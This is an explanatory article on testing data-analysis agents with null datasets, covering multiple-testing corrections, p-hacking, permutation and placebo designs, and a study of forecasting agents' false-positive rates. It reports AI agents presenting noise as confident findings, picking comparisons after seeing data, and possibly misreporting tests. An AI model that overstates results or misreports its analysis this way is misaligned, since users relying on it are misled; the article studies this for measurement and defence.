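# Testing data-analysis agents on datasets with no true effect

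## False positives and the idea of data with nothing to find

A planted-null test measures how often a data-analysis agent reports an effect that does not exist. The agent is a language model that writes and runs code to analyze a dataset, then states a conclusion. The experimenter gives it a null dataset, which is constructed so that the effect under study is absent, and records its verdict, the final statement on whether the effect exists. The agent's false-positive rate is the share of null datasets on which it reports an effect. Researchers ran the main experiments on agents in 2025 and 2026, but the method is older than language models. Much of its vocabulary comes from the 2010s, when psychologists and statisticians argued about how easily honest researchers find effects in noise.

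In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski simulated data on 100 people, with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural indicators, all of them random noise. He gave the file to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked whether it held any interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that people with more education take part in fewer leisure activities each month (a rank correlation of −0.23, p = 0.019), and that people with no formal education reported nearly 2.5 times as many activities as people with undergraduate degrees (p = 0.007). It also drew a graph and offered a reason for a slight increase among postgraduates.

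He then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons it had made. Claude Code replied that it had run about 25 tests and that no result remained significant after correcting for them. The agent could do the right calculation, but did so only when prompted by someone who already knew the answer. In a new session on the same file, Claude Code reported different findings in the same confident tone. Women reported about twice as many leisure activities as men (12.4 a month against 5.8, p = 0.0001), and the link between screen time and physical activity reversed with age and varied with occupation. Each finding came with a paragraph on why it mattered. The two sessions show that an agent's false positives can look much like real results, but they give no error rate, and a request for "interesting patterns" invites a search.

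### p-values and the cost of many tests

A p-value such as 0.019 comes from a significance test, which starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. Here the null hypothesis is that education and leisure are unrelated. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. If education and leisure were unrelated, about 19 in every 1,000 samples of 100 people would show a rank correlation at least as strong as the one Claude Code found.

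A p-value describes how well the data fit a hypothesis, not how probable the hypothesis is. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against reading it as the probability that a finding is a fluke. In Kucharski's file, p was 0.019, but the probability that the finding was a fluke was 100%, not 1.9%.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p falls below 0.05. The choice of 0.05 is mostly a habit. Wasserstein and Lazar repeat the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach it because journals use it, and people use it because colleges taught it to them. They add that a p-value near 0.05 is, on its own, only weak evidence against the null hypothesis. The threshold does provide a known error rate. An analyst who chooses one test in advance, on data that meet the test's assumptions, will find a significant result in about 5% of datasets with no true effect.

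Suppose now that the analyst runs m independent tests on data with nothing in them. Each test has a probability of 0.95 of giving the correct, non-significant result. Because the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, and all m tests come out correctly with probability 0.95^m. The chance of at least one false positive is what remains:

1 − 0.95^m

For m = 20, 0.95^20 is about 0.36, so the chance is 64%. It passes one half at 14 tests, and at 25, the number that Claude Code gave for its own search, it stands at 72%. The same reasoning gives the chance that the best of 25 independent tests reaches p = 0.019 or lower: 1 − 0.981^25, or 38%. Noise produces "findings" like the one about education all the time. (Tests on one dataset usually share variables and so are not independent, which tends to bring these percentages down somewhat. The expected number of false positives, 0.05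 × m, stays the same either way.)

A multiple-testing correction restores the 5% by making each test harder to pass. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, or equivalently multiplies each p-value by it. That is where Claude Code got the adjusted figure in its second reply, 25 × 0.019 = 0.475. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and loses fewer real effects. *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data*, a methodological article, sets out the steps: the article has the analyst sort the K p-values from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, and stop at the first failure. With four tests it might go like this:

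| Rank | p-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | significant |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | significant |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | not significant, stop |
| 4 | 0.040 | no comparison | not significant |

Without a correction, all four results would count as significant. Bonferroni, which uses a threshold of 0.0125 for every test, would keep only the first. The result in the last row is not significant under Holm, even though 0.040 is below Holm's final threshold of 0.05, because the procedure stopped at an earlier row.

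To prove the guarantee, suppose that m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. Before the procedure wrongly rejects the first of these, it can have rejected only false hypotheses, so it is still dividing 0.05 by m₀ or more. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value of 0.05/m₀ or less, and the chance of this is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀ = 0.05. The proof does not require the tests to be independent. However, the stricter thresholds lower the detection rate, which is the share of datasets with a true effect on which the analyst reports one (statisticians call this power).

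### Searches that nobody counts

All of this assumes that the analyst knows how many tests to correct for and reports them all. Often neither is true. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices, covering the outcome, sample, control variables, model and test. Most questions allow many defensible specifications on the same data, which is known as analytic flexibility. P-hacking means trying several specifications and reporting a significant one without accounting for the other attempts. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) lists twelve distinct p-hacking strategies.

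In outcome switching, the analyst replaces the outcome chosen in advance with another that gave a better result. Clinical trials are the best place to look for it, because investigators register their outcomes before they start. The COMPare project compared registered and published outcomes in 67 trials from five leading medical journals. It found 354 registered outcomes missing from the articles and 357 new ones added without comment, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. A mismatch does not prove that anyone chose an outcome for its result. *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching* points out that investigators who register a vague outcome can still compute several versions of it and present the most favourable, which would not show up as a mismatch.

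Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used a simulation to measure how often such choices produce false positives. It was in effect a planted-null test of human habits. For each scenario they drew 15,000 samples from a normal distribution, so that no condition could have an effect. The basic design had 20 observations per group. They then analysed each sample as a flexible psychologist might and counted the samples in which at least one analysis reached p < 0.05.

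| What the analyst may do | Samples with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Choose between two correlated outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
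| All four together | 60.7% |

The last row, which combines all four practices, is the best-known result. If the practices were four separate chances of a false positive, their individual rates would combine to about 36%. The actual rate is higher because each outcome can be tested with each choice of covariate, pair of conditions and sample size, which makes roughly 70 specifications. The rate would be far higher still if those specifications did not overlap heavily. A stricter threshold reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, since all four practices together still reached p < 0.01 in 21.5% of samples.

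Simmons and colleagues also produced a false positive with real participants. They reported that, among 20 students, those who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040). A song cannot change a listener's age, so there was no true effect to find. Later in the paper, they disclosed that they had tested 34 students, used a third song, collected about a dozen other measures, and checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The reported analysis also controlled for father's age, and without that control the p-value was 0.33. They asked researchers to disclose such choices. They rejected a Bonferroni-style correction, arguing that nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given result and that, without an explicit rule for adjusting the threshold for each one, the correction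 could itself become another choice.

Schimmack, in *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), disputes the lesson people drew from the 60.7%. He objects that no single practice raised the false-positive rate above 12.6%, and that using all four in every study would be close to fraud. He estimates that 15 to 18% of significant results in social psychology are false, with wide margins of error. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, found signs of p-hacking throughout the sciences but judged its effect weak compared with the real effects under study. Both are fair points about journals, but they are less reassuring about software that can run 70 specifications in minutes. The comparison with real effects also doesn't apply to a null dataset, which has none.

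An analyst can also inflate the error rate while running only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish three cases, where y is the data, φ the analyst's choices and T the test statistic. If the analyst fixes φ beforehand, the test is T(y; φ) and the error rate stays at 5%. In what they call fishing, the analyst computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. In the intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), the analyst runs a single test but chooses it after seeing the data, and would have chosen differently had the data been different. The tests the analyst would have run on other data matter because a p-value describes what would happen across all the datasets that chance might have produced.

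Gelman and Loken give the example of a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its problems concern health care or the military. If the expected pattern appeared only among men, the researchers could explain it by saying that men are more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, by saying that women are more sensitive to context. An analyst who notices the pattern among men and tests it there has run only one test, in good faith, but would have reported several other patterns just as sincerely. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because researchers who know that they never fished conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them. Gelman repeats in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) that "I only did one comparison" is no defence if the data influenced the choice of comparison.

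Claude Code, for example, acknowledged in its second reply to Kucharski that it had chosen the two most extreme education groups for the comparison that gave p = 0.007 after seeing the pattern. Someone counting the tests in its code would have counted that comparison as a single test.

### Four sources of a false positive

An agent can answer "yes" on a null dataset because of chance, a lenient standard of evidence, an uncorrected search or a false report. Distinguishing these causes matters because each needs a different fix.

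Even an analyst who does everything right, running one test fixed beforehand, will get a false positive on 5% of null datasets by chance. Repeating the test on fresh data will usually reveal the error. An analyst with a lenient standard may also run only one test, but accepts weak evidence. Accepting p < 0.1 gives a false positive on 10% of null datasets, and treating any difference between two averages as an effect gives one on nearly all of them. Uncorrected search includes both p-hacking and forking paths, whatever the analyst intended. Correcting for the number of tests controls these false positives if the tests can be counted. Otherwise, a plan written before anyone sees the data prevents them.

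A false report misstates what the analyst did, for example by describing twenty tests as one or giving a p-value that no code produced. No significance threshold helps with this, so someone has to compare the report with the record of the analysis. A false report can be hard to distinguish from an uncorrected search, since a write-up may mislead by leaving things out. Simmons and colleagues insisted that the short version of their Beatles study was truthful. Disclosure rules appealed to them partly because the same omission would then become a false statement.

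The second session's result, a gap between women and men at p = 0.0001, is hard to classify. It passes a correction for 25 tests and would pass one for 500. Eleven variables make 55 pairs, and 55 independent tests on noise would produce a p-value that small in about one dataset in 180. The result may have been rare luck, or the session may have searched hundreds of subgroups, used a test that did not suit the data, or misreported the number. The result is stranger because the first session claimed to have covered all pairwise correlations and group comparisons in the same file, and it called p = 0.019 the strongest result. The replies alone do not show which explanation is right.

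### Why the null has to be known

We know the result was wrong only because Kucharski made the data. Had the file come from a real survey, a gap between women and men in leisure activities would have looked plausible, and a user who had delegated the analysis for lack of statistical training could not have challenged it. Scientists usually check a result by repeating the study, but as Simmons and colleagues note, a failed replication is never conclusive, because null results have many possible causes. Schimmack goes further and considers false positives mathematical entities that nobody can observe in real data, because a false positive requires an effect of exactly zero and no measurement can distinguish zero from a tiny effect. He takes this as a reason to stop worrying about them, but a test of data-analysis agents can solve the problem by using data in which the effect is zero by design.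 The experimenter can generate the data without the effect, or break the link between two variables by shuffling one of them, so that every "yes" from the agent is an error that anyone can count.

Gelman and Loken's case against a published study rests on what the researchers would have done with different data. The researchers can always reply that they would have done the same analysis, and readers have to judge whether that is true. With an agent, an experimenter can test this by giving it a hundred null datasets and letting it choose how to analyse each one. Running a single test, chosen in advance, on each dataset at the 5% level would produce about five false positives. If the agent produces thirty, chance is no longer a serious explanation, even if each report describes a single reasonable test.

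The approach also applies to analyses that don't use p-values. *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis* (Frailey, 2026) describes a second experiment by Kucharski, in which Microsoft Copilot compared written survey responses from people who supposedly lived in different countries. The responses were simulated and identical across countries, so sampling chance could not have produced a difference. Copilot still described many differences, apparently based on preconceptions about the people who live in those countries.

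Besides counting errors on null data, the experimenter needs to measure how often the agent detects an effect in comparable datasets that contain one. An agent that always answered "no effect" would have a false-positive rate of zero but be useless.

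## How null datasets are built and scored

An experimenter can obtain a null dataset by simulating it, by shuffling one column of a real dataset, by shuffling every column, or by using data from a study that found no effect. These approaches preserve different amounts of the structure in real data, and that structure causes many false positives. For example, an analysis method that gives false positives 5% of the time on pure noise can give them half the time when neighbouring observations are similar.

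### Simulating data with the effect set to zero

Simulation gives the most control. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, generated series of monthly investment returns and asked agents to build a model that would forecast them better than their past average. Each series follows two equations:

r(t+1) = μ + β·x(t) + ε(t+1)

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + u(t+1)

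Here r is the return, x a candidate predictor, μ a constant, and ε and u random shocks. The coefficient β is the effect, so the dataset is null when β is zero, whatever the other values are. The persistence φ, which Liu set to 0.5 or 0.95 in the main design, determines how much of a predictor's value carries over to the next month. Seven more predictors, unrelated to returns in every dataset, are decoys.

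A simulated dataset contains only the structure that the experimenter wrote into it. In half of the main conditions, Liu set the correlation between the shocks to the return and the predictor to −0.8, a well-known problem that can bias the ordinary regression estimate of β in a limited sample even when β is zero. The equations do not produce the missing values and coding mistakes found in real files.

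The recipe fails when the generator creates an unintended pattern. In an earlier batch of Liu's data, the shocks came from a finite pool, and some models forecast returns by matching the repeated sequences.

### Shuffling the exposure or the outcome

Permutation starts from real data and randomly reorders the values of one variable. Suppose six patients received between 1 and 6 milligrams of a drug and rated their pain relief from 1 to 6. The experimenter keeps each patient's rating and randomly reassigns the six doses among the patients.

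| Patient | Relief | Real dose | Shuffle A | Shuffle B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Correlation with relief | | 0.89 | 0.14 | −0.94 |
| p-value | | 0.019 | 0.79 | 0.005 |

Each column contains the numbers 1 to 6 once, so the correlation is 1 − D/35, where D is the sum of the squared differences between dose and relief. With the real doses, D is 4 and the correlation is 0.89. Shuffle A raises D to 30, which leaves a correlation of only 0.14. Shuffle B raises D to 68, and the correlation becomes −0.94, so higher doses appear to bring less relief.

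There are 720 ways to deal out six doses, all equally likely. With six patients, the usual test calls a correlation significant beyond ±0.811, which requires D to be at most 6 or at least 64. One order has D = 0, five have D = 2, six have D = 4 and nine have D = 6, which makes 21. Reversing the doses in each of these gives another 21 with a strong negative correlation. So 42 of the 720 orders, or 5.8%, are significant. (The figure is not exactly 5% because such a small table allows only a few dozen different correlations. In larger tables it approaches 5%.)

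Permutation guarantees that only chance links dose and relief, but a particular table can still show a correlation well away from zero. An experimenter who threw away shuffles like B would be left with weaker correlations than chance usually produces, which would make the agents look more careful than they are.

Shuffling the exposure, here the dose, preserves the distribution of every column and all the relations among the other columns. If older patients reported less relief before the shuffle, they still do afterward. But the shuffle breaks the link between dose and age, and so removes confounding, in which a third factor drives both exposure and outcome. Shuffling the outcome, here relief, preserves the link between dose and age but breaks the link between age and relief. It also preserves any effect of the drug on other outcomes in the file. If the drug really reduces days off work,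 an agent that switches to that outcome will report a real effect. The exposure is therefore the safer column to shuffle when a file has several outcomes.

Shuffling a column always breaks its links to the other columns, but it gives a realistic null only if the values are exchangeable. That is, if the exposure had no effect, any order of its values would have been as likely as the observed one. Values that drift over time are not exchangeable, and neither are patients' doses if some hospitals dose differently from others. Drift and grouping are a major source of false positives, and shuffling individual values removes them.

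Shuffling within groups has a different problem, which is that it preserves differences between groups. If one hospital gives higher doses and also treats healthier patients, higher doses will still correlate with more relief across the whole dataset after the doses are shuffled inside each hospital. An agent that attributes this correlation to the drug is wrong about the cause, although the correlation itself is real.

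### Placebo laws

The alternative is to reassign the exposure in whole blocks, so that it keeps its pattern over time. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, did this to test difference-in-differences, a standard method in economics that estimates a law's effect by comparing the change in an outcome in states that passed the law with the change in states that did not. They took survey data on American women's wages from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 states and a year at random, and pretended that those states had passed a law that year. They estimated the law's "effect", then repeated the process with a new law at least 200 times for each version of the analysis. Since the laws were fictitious, about 5% of the estimates should have been significant. To measure how often each version detected a real effect, they raised wages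 in the data by about 2% in the affected states after the law and ran the analyses again.

| Analysis | Significant, no effect | Significant, 2% effect added |
|---|---|---|
| Individual women, conventional errors | 67.5% | 85.5% |
| Individual women, errors correlated within a state and year | 44% | 74% |
| State averages, states resampled for each test | 49% | 66.3% |
| State averages, laws that switch on and off at random | 5% | 98.8% |

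The rate in the first row is high partly because women in the same state and year share economic shocks, so they are not independent observations. Allowing for this brings the rate down to 44%. Most of the remaining excess comes from correlation across years. A state with unusually high wages this year tends to have them next year too, and a law stays in force once passed. Twenty-one yearly averages from one state therefore carry less information than 21 independent ones, but the conventional formula treats them as independent and so overstates the estimate's precision.

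In the last row, the laws applied in ten randomly chosen years and lapsed in the others. The wages were as persistent as before, but the false-positive rate fell to 5%. Shuffling the exposure across individual data rows has much the same effect, so it would have hidden the fault that the earlier placebo laws revealed.

A randomly assigned law might coincide with a real one, so these datasets might not be true nulls. Bertrand and colleagues therefore simulated wages with strong persistence and no laws at all, and still found a significant effect in 37% of cases. Of the 92 published papers they surveyed, 65 were open to this problem and only five attempted a correction. The working-paper version also uses the placebo laws to correct the problem. The spread of the placebo estimates shows how large an "effect" chance can produce, and a real law's estimate has to stand out from that spread.

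### Shuffling every column

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffle each column of a benchmark dataset independently. They call this a null-defining perturbation because it puts the agent in a setting where the right answer is known. Each column keeps its name and distribution, but only chance correlations remain between columns. No confounder or side effect remains, so any relation the agent claims to find is a false positive, whichever outcome, controls and subgroup it chose.

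Shuffling each column separately makes the dataset less realistic. A ten-year-old may have thirty years of work experience, and height in inches no longer matches height in centimetres. An agent that notices may answer "no" because the file looks broken, which is weak evidence of how it would treat a plausible one. An agent that doesn't notice has an easier task than usual, because no third variable links the exposure to the outcome. The column names make the task harder because they still suggest which result to expect, as the country names apparently did for Copilot in Kucharski's experiment.

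Rewolinski and colleagues also mention replacing the outcome with random draws. This keeps the relations among the predictors, so the file looks less odd.

### Reusing a published null

A published null is a real dataset whose published analysis found no clear effect. The relations between its variables are left unchanged, so the data doesn't look artificial. Experiments that test coding agents under pressure from a user rely on such datasets. Their weakness is that a true effect is unlikely but still possible. The original study may have missed a small effect or one confined to a subgroup, and the treatment may affect secondary outcomes, so an agent that reports an effect could be correct.

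If the published study was in the model's training data, the model may also answer "no" from memory without a competent analysis, which would make its false-positive rate misleadingly low. Liu found that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, could recall some historical returns of published investment factors without using tools. In the simulated data, Liu rescaled the predictors at random and sometimes reversed their signs to make the series harder to recognise. An experimenter can do the same to a published dataset and rename its columns.

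### Scans of resting brains

Neuroscientists have made null datasets from real data by inventing the exposure. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and researchers use it to look for regions that respond to a task. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) used scans of 499 healthy people at rest and ran about 3 million group analyses as if those people had been performing a task on a made-up schedule. Any region that seemed to respond to the task was a false positive.

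A scan consists of many thousands of small volumes called voxels. Because analysis software tests each one, it corrects for multiple testing so that only 5% of whole analyses should contain any false positive. In *Cluster failure*, three common packages met this standard when they tested voxels one at a time but not when they tested clusters. A cluster test first keeps the voxels that pass an initial cut-off, then checks whether neighbouring voxels among them form a larger region than chance would produce. In NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols gives false-positive rates of 50% or more for a lenient initial cut-off of p = 0.01. The rates were much lower with a cut-off of 0.001, but still almost always above 5%. The packages assumed that the similarity between voxels fades quickly with distance, but in real scans some similarity persists over long distances.

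The paper had implied that the problem affected 40,000 studies. Nichols and his co-authors corrected this, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 had used the lenient cut-off. Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that cluster tests are invalid only with a lenient cut-off, and that this was well known and consistent with the theory. Their objection limits the finding to tests that use such a cut-off, but researchers had still used it even though the fault was known.

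Critics also doubted that resting scans are a true null, and they were partly right. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced some of the false positives to a large vein, whose signal sometimes correlated with the invented schedule at the same place in many people. The problem was worst in scans from Oulu, one of three sites. Comparing two groups cancels such an artefact because both groups have it, but averaging over one group does not.

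The artefact even affected permutation tests, which otherwise kept the error rate near 5%. A one-group test has no group labels to shuffle, so it randomly flips the sign of each person's result, which is valid only if the errors are symmetric around zero. Cleaning the scans and testing for effects in both directions brought the rate back to about 5%, although the cleaning program had to be retrained for the Oulu data.

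### Verdicts, p-values and logs

The simplest way to score an agent on a null dataset is by its verdict, which is also what a user will act on. Liu allowed three verdicts: the model will beat the past average, it will not, or the agent found no predictability. Only the first counted as positive. Rewolinski and colleagues ask for a number from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). This records how convinced the agent is, but the experimenter must decide which scores count as "yes". Experimenters cannot tell from the verdict alone whether an error came from luck, a lenient standard, a search or a false report.

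Reported p-values help separate these causes. A "yes" with p = 0.08 suggests a lenient standard. If far more than 5% of an agent's reported p-values on null data fall below 0.05, the agent probably selected among several tests, used one that doesn't suit the data (as with the placebo laws), or misreported the numbers.

The log of all specifications tried can usually show whether a false positive came from bad luck, an uncorrected search, or a made-up result. Suppose an agent reports an effect with p = 0.03. If the log contains one suitable test, bad luck is a reasonable explanation. If it contains twelve, the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is 0.36, and the agent failed to correct for the number of tests it ran. If no test in the log produced 0.03, the report is false. The log should come from the system that runs the code, since an agent's own list may leave things out. Even a complete log can't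 reveal forking paths, where the agent's choice of analysis depends on the data. Those can be detected only from the agent's error rate over many null datasets.

### Planting a true effect

The experimenter needs datasets that differ from the null ones only in having an effect, to tell a careful agent from one that always answers "no effect". In a simulation, the experimenter creates them by raising β. Liu chose values of β at which the predictor explains 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of the variance in returns.

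Rewolinski and colleagues plant effects in real datasets. They fit a regression, take its predicted outcomes Ŷ, and build a new outcome Ŷ + ε, where the noise ε has variance

Var(Ŷ) × (1 − s)/s

and s is the share of the variance that the signal should explain. For s = 10% the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, and for s = 1% it has 99 times. The planted effect has to match the question. In two of their datasets the question asked about one direction and the signal ran in the other, so the agent's answers moved towards "no" as the signal grew. Scoring those answers as missed effects would be a mistake.

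Detection rates also mean little without false-positive rates. In the first row of the placebo-law table, the method detects 85.5% of the planted effects, more than in the two rows below, but it also reports effects for 67.5% of laws that never existed. To compare an agent fairly with a conventional test, Liu adjusts the test's significance level until its false-positive rate equals the agent's, then compares detection rates. Liu counts any "yes" on a dataset with a true effect as a detection, even if the agent picked the wrong predictor, so some detections may be lucky guesses.

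### How many null datasets are enough

Suppose an agent makes no errors on 20 null datasets. A 95% interval gives the range of true error rates that are reasonably compatible with this result. The version that Liu uses, the Wilson interval, includes every rate p for which the observed share p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

With no errors, p̂ is 0 and the condition simplifies to p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84). For n = 20, the upper limit is 3.84/23.84, or 16%. Twenty clean results are therefore weak evidence that an agent is careful, since an agent that errs on 10% of null datasets would produce them about one time in eight. The upper limit falls below 5% only after 73 null datasets without an error.

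One of Liu's agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, reported an effect in 18 of 110 null datasets, or 16.4%, with a 95% interval from 10.6% to 24.4%. If the true rate were 10.6%, the standard error would be √(0.106 × 0.894/110) = 2.9 percentage points, and the observed share would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. If the true rate were 24.4%, the standard error would be 4.1 points, and the observed share would be 1.96 standard errors below it. The interval excludes 5%, so the agent almost certainly reports false effects more often than a single valid test at the 5% level would. The result is consistent with true rates as far apart as 12% and 23%, and halving the interval's width would take about four times as many datasets.

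Repeated runs on the same dataset don't count towards this total. If a null dataset contains a chance correlation like the one in shuffle B, every run will encounter it, so five runs on each of 20 datasets provide less information than one run on each of 100. Liu therefore treats the dataset as the unit and counts only the first run on each in the main error rates.

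## Forecasting returns from simulated series with no signal

Claims that investment returns can be forecast are common and hard to check, because a real signal would be so weak that a few bad years would not refute the claim. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined 29 variables that 26 papers had proposed as predictors of stock market returns. More than a third no longer had a significant relation to returns even in the data used for fitting, and half of the rest forecast poorly on new data. An agent that finds no signal in real returns may therefore be right, or it may have searched badly. Liu simulated the returns so that the right answer was known.

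### The data and the task

In Liu's equations, β sets how strongly the predictor x affects the next month's return, and φ sets how persistent x is. The agent sees 700 months of returns and eight candidate predictors (x and the seven decoys) in shuffled order. Liu withholds a further 360 months to evaluate the forecasting model that the agent submits.

The strength of a signal is its population R², the share of the variance in returns that the predictor explains:

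R² = β² × Var(x) / Var(r)

Simulated monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3%. The strongest signal in the main experiment has an R² of 1%, so the predictable part of the return has a standard deviation of only √0.01 × 3% = 0.3%.

A rough calculation shows that a signal this weak is hard to detect. In a regression on n months, the true predictor's t-statistic (its estimated effect divided by the standard error) averages about √(n × R²), which here is √7, or about 2.6, with a standard deviation of about 1. An analyst who knew in advance which predictor to test would need a t-statistic above 1.96 and would get one about 75% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for nine candidates, the threshold rises to 2.77 and the detection rate falls to about 45%. With an R² of 0.25%, even the analyst who knew the right predictor would detect the signal only about a quarter of the time.

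The main experiment has 350 datasets. There are 80 at each R² of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1%, split evenly among the four combinations of two persistence values and two correlations between the shocks. The remaining 30 also have an R² of 0 but use an especially persistent predictor (φ = 0.98), bringing the total number of null datasets to 110. Liu included them because correlated shocks bias the ordinary regression estimate, and *Nickell Meets Stambaugh* (2024) notes that this bias is particularly severe when the predictor is persistent.

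Liu tested four agents. Three use the commercial models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI sells Terra at half the price of Sol, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The fourth agent uses Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model from Alibaba with freely available weights, which Liu ran on a single workstation.

The agent is asked for a model that it believes will beat the average of all past returns, and is told that it may conclude that no model does. Before opening the data, it must state how likely it thinks it is to succeed. It then has 40 calls for running code and logging the specifications it evaluates. It finishes by giving one of the three permitted verdicts and its estimate of the probability that its model will beat the average in the later months. The neutral instructions don't specify how strong the evidence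 must be.

### How often the agents found a signal

For comparison, Liu ran a conventional regression test on the same datasets. It regresses returns separately on each of nine candidates, the eight supplied plus the average return over the past year. The standard errors allow for changing volatility and correlation between nearby months. The test reports a signal if any candidate is still significant at 5% after Holm's correction.

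| | False positives, 110 null datasets | Detection, R² = 0.25% | Detection, R² = 0.5% | Detection, R² = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 42% | 57% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 30% | 40% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 50% | 59% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 30% | 40% | 44% |
| Regression test | 8% | 22% | 31% | 56% |

All four agents gave more false positives than the regression test. Opus reported a signal in 28 null datasets where the test reported none, and the test reported a signal in 0 where Opus reported none. These counts were 10 and 1 for Sol, 40 and 1 for Terra, and 38 and 8 for Qwen. The agents and the test analyzed the same data, so an unlucky set of datasets cannot explain the differences.

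Persistence does not seem to be the main cause either. Opus gave false positives on 27% of the 30 null datasets with the especially persistent predictor and on 36% of the other 80. The rates for Sol and Terra were only slightly higher on those 30 than on the rest.

Qwen's 35% is close to Opus's 34%, but Qwen reported a signal in 40% of the 80 ordinary null datasets and in 44% of the datasets with the strongest signal, so its verdict is almost useless for telling whether a dataset contains a signal. This may be partly because the task was too hard for Qwen, since only 74% of its runs ended with a forecasting model that Liu could evaluate.

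The absolute rates are probably somewhat too high, because the 80 ordinary null datasets happened to contain more chance significant results than expected. At least one of the eight candidates was significant at 5% before any correction in 41 of them (51%), compared with about 39% of 8,000 fresh simulations. A random draw of 80 would contain 41 or more such datasets only about one time in 60.

Opus reported a signal in 29 of the 80 datasets (36%). These false positives came from 26 of the 41 datasets with a misleading candidate (63%) and only three of the other 39 (8%). If misleading candidates had been as common as in the simulations (39%), its false positive rate would have been about 0.39 × 63% + 0.61 × 8% = 29%. That is still several times the regression test's rate.

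### Comparing detection at equal false-positive rates

In the table, Opus and Terra seem better at finding weak signals than the regression test. The difference was larger in an earlier batch of datasets, where Opus reported a signal in 38% of the datasets with a weak one, compared with 8% for the conventional procedure Liu had chosen in advance. Liu had predicted that Opus would detect fewer than the procedure.

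However, the agents also gave more false positives. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), a paper on econometric tests, calls it unreasonable to compare tests that differ noticeably in how often they reject a true null hypothesis. The usual remedy is size adjustment, where "size" means a test's false-positive rate. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes software for comparing forecasts, runs a test on 5,000 simulated datasets with no effect and uses the 95th percentile of the test statistic as the new threshold. The test then gives false positives in exactly 5% of those datasets, and its detection rate at that threshold can be compared with that of any other test adjusted the same way.

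An agent has no threshold that an experimenter can turn, so Liu adjusted the regression test to match the agent. For Opus the steps were as follows:

1. Count the agent's false positives on the 80 ordinary null datasets, which gives 36%.
2. Run the regression test on 8,000 new null datasets and record the smallest corrected p-value in each.
3. Find the significance level at which the test would report a signal in 36% of them.
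4. Apply the test at that level to data with a true signal and count its detections.

At an R² of 1%, the adjusted test detected 83% of the signals, compared with Opus's 74%.

| | False positives, 80 null datasets | Detection, R² = 1% | Difference from adjusted test, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 74% | −10 (−21 to +2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | −10 (−24 to +7) |
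| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42% | 84% | −3 (−13 to +7) |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 44% | −42 (−54 to −29) |

The agents' apparent advantage disappears in this comparison. Nobody would use a regression test that reports a signal in 36% of null datasets, but it would find at least as many weak signals as Opus does. The agents made extra detections because they accepted weaker evidence, and there is no evidence here that they search the data better than a routine that tests each candidate in turn. The intervals for the three commercial agents all include zero, so they don't show that these agents are worse either.

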